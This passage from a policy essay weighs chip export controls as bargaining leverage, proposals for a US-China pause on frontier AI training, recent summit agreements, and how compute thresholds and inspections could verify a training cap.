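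A threat of this kind works only if the allies can make conditions harder for Chinese developers than they already are, and can stop if China agrees. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed some of the measures the allies could have threatened. According to Rhodium Group, it closed the gap that had let Chinese developers rent American computing in overseas data centres, and required new licences for five countries where chips are often diverted. The measures still available mostly involve tools and servicing, and Washington needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to impose them.

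Threatening to withhold finished chips may put little pressure on Beijing, which has itself limited purchases of American chips to push companies towards domestic ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others argue that tighter controls would speed up that effort and waste a chance to keep China dependent. Threatening to withhold chipmaking tools would put more pressure on Beijing, since Chinese factories still buy as many foreign tools as they can. That pressure will also weaken as Chinese toolmakers improve, so an offer made in 2027 would be worth more to Beijing than the same offer in 2030.

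If the allies kept a promise to relax controls by selling China a million chips and the deal then collapsed, they could not get the chips back. Renting computing power to China would be a safer concession, because operators could end access within a day. Rhodium Group estimates that if Chinese rentals were channelled through large American cloud companies, the United States would still go from having 7 times China's computing power in 2027 to having 5 or 3 times as much by 2030, depending on China's own production.

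A statute like the MATCH Act would strengthen the threat by showing that the United States was serious, but it could also make the promise harder to believe, because the president would find it harder to lift controls that Congress had written into law. The allies would have the opposite problem. The Dutch, for example, would find it easy to support the promise but hard to support the threat, because ASML would welcome a deal that reopened the Chinese market.

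### China as a founding party

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues centres on the United States and China from the start, and neither would halt before the other. If the agreement held, the objection's first premise would be false, and the allies would not need to worry about how fast China could catch up.

To bring China into the agreement, Washington would have to promise it equal terms that Beijing could verify, including by sending Chinese inspectors to American training runs. It would also have to let China buy AI chips for monitored data centres. Chip denial would then be the penalty for countries outside the agreement, so continuing to deny chips to China after it joined would undermine the bargain. The threat is sanctions, and ultimately force, if China stays out and tries to build superintelligence.

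The obvious disadvantage is delay, because nothing stops until both governments sign. A common limit would also let China train up to the same ceiling as the United States, so the American lead in models would shrink by design. Supporters of Goldstein and Salib's view would accept that to get an agreement, but people who believe that democracies must stay ahead would see it as a reason to refuse one.

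Two American think tanks have proposed smaller first steps that would not require China to accept a halt or the United States to lift any controls. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to raise pacing in their September talks, define urgent safety concerns and consider sharing research. IFP recommends that the governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.

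| | Amodei | Goldstein and Salib | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When China joins | After the democracies coordinate | Through a bargain made under threat | At the start |
| What the allies must promise | To slow their own developers | To end throttling and let China draw level | Equal limits, inspections and access to chips |
| What they must threaten | Continued controls | Tighter controls, which they can reverse | Exclusion, sanctions and finally force |
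| Effect of chip denial on agreement | Protects the lead but gives China little reason to sign | Helps if China believes it will end | Helps until China joins, then harms |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks so far are closest to the think tanks' small steps. Their starting point was a modest agreement between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024 that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had made discussion of the subject more pragmatic.

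Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced the first new mechanisms. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council published almost the same terms. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the State Council and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept calling it AI.

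Neither text limits training. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Beijing Review, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

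The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it would not affect a company training a larger model.

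Washington had issued its rule on rented computing only days earlier, so in this case chip controls did not prevent a modest agreement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two sides left their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved. A cap on training would directly involve that dispute, so the Shenzhen meeting is only weak evidence that China would accept a cap while the controls continued.

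### How verification limits a deal

An incident channel needs almost no verification, because each government decides what to report. A limit on training must be verified, and lower limits require more intrusive checks. China would need nearly 1.5 million H100e to train a model with 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Analysts have measured a Chinese site of 81,000 H100e from satellite images and company disclosures, so they would probably notice one 18 times as large, though not necessarily many small sites working together. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 290 chips, which fit in one room, so nobody could check a limit that low from outside.

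A limit on the pace of research would be harder still to verify, because developers can make progress through algorithms and small experiments. Amodei's evaluators could watch for such progress inside American companies. China would have to give evaluators the same access to its own companies, and American companies would have to accept evaluators China trusted. Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

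Until inspections improve, a lead can partly substitute for them. If China could hide a violation for six months and advanced at a speed of 1 during that time, the allies would need a six-month lead to be sure of not falling behind. That would use up most of the seven to nine months they have now. If inspectors could detect a violation within a month, a one-month lead would be enough.

China has more to fear from cheating than the United States does, because it would start the agreement behind and American developers have about ten times as many chips, which would make a secret training run easier to hide. Chinese leaders would therefore want strict inspection of American data centres, even if they disliked inspection of their own.

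If the allies used up their lead on a halt without China before methods for detecting cheating existed, they would have no margin left for a halt that included China. If they had a seven-month lead and halted for four months, and China gained one month on them for each month of the halt, they would have three months left. They could then rely on a deal with China only if inspectors could detect cheating within that time.
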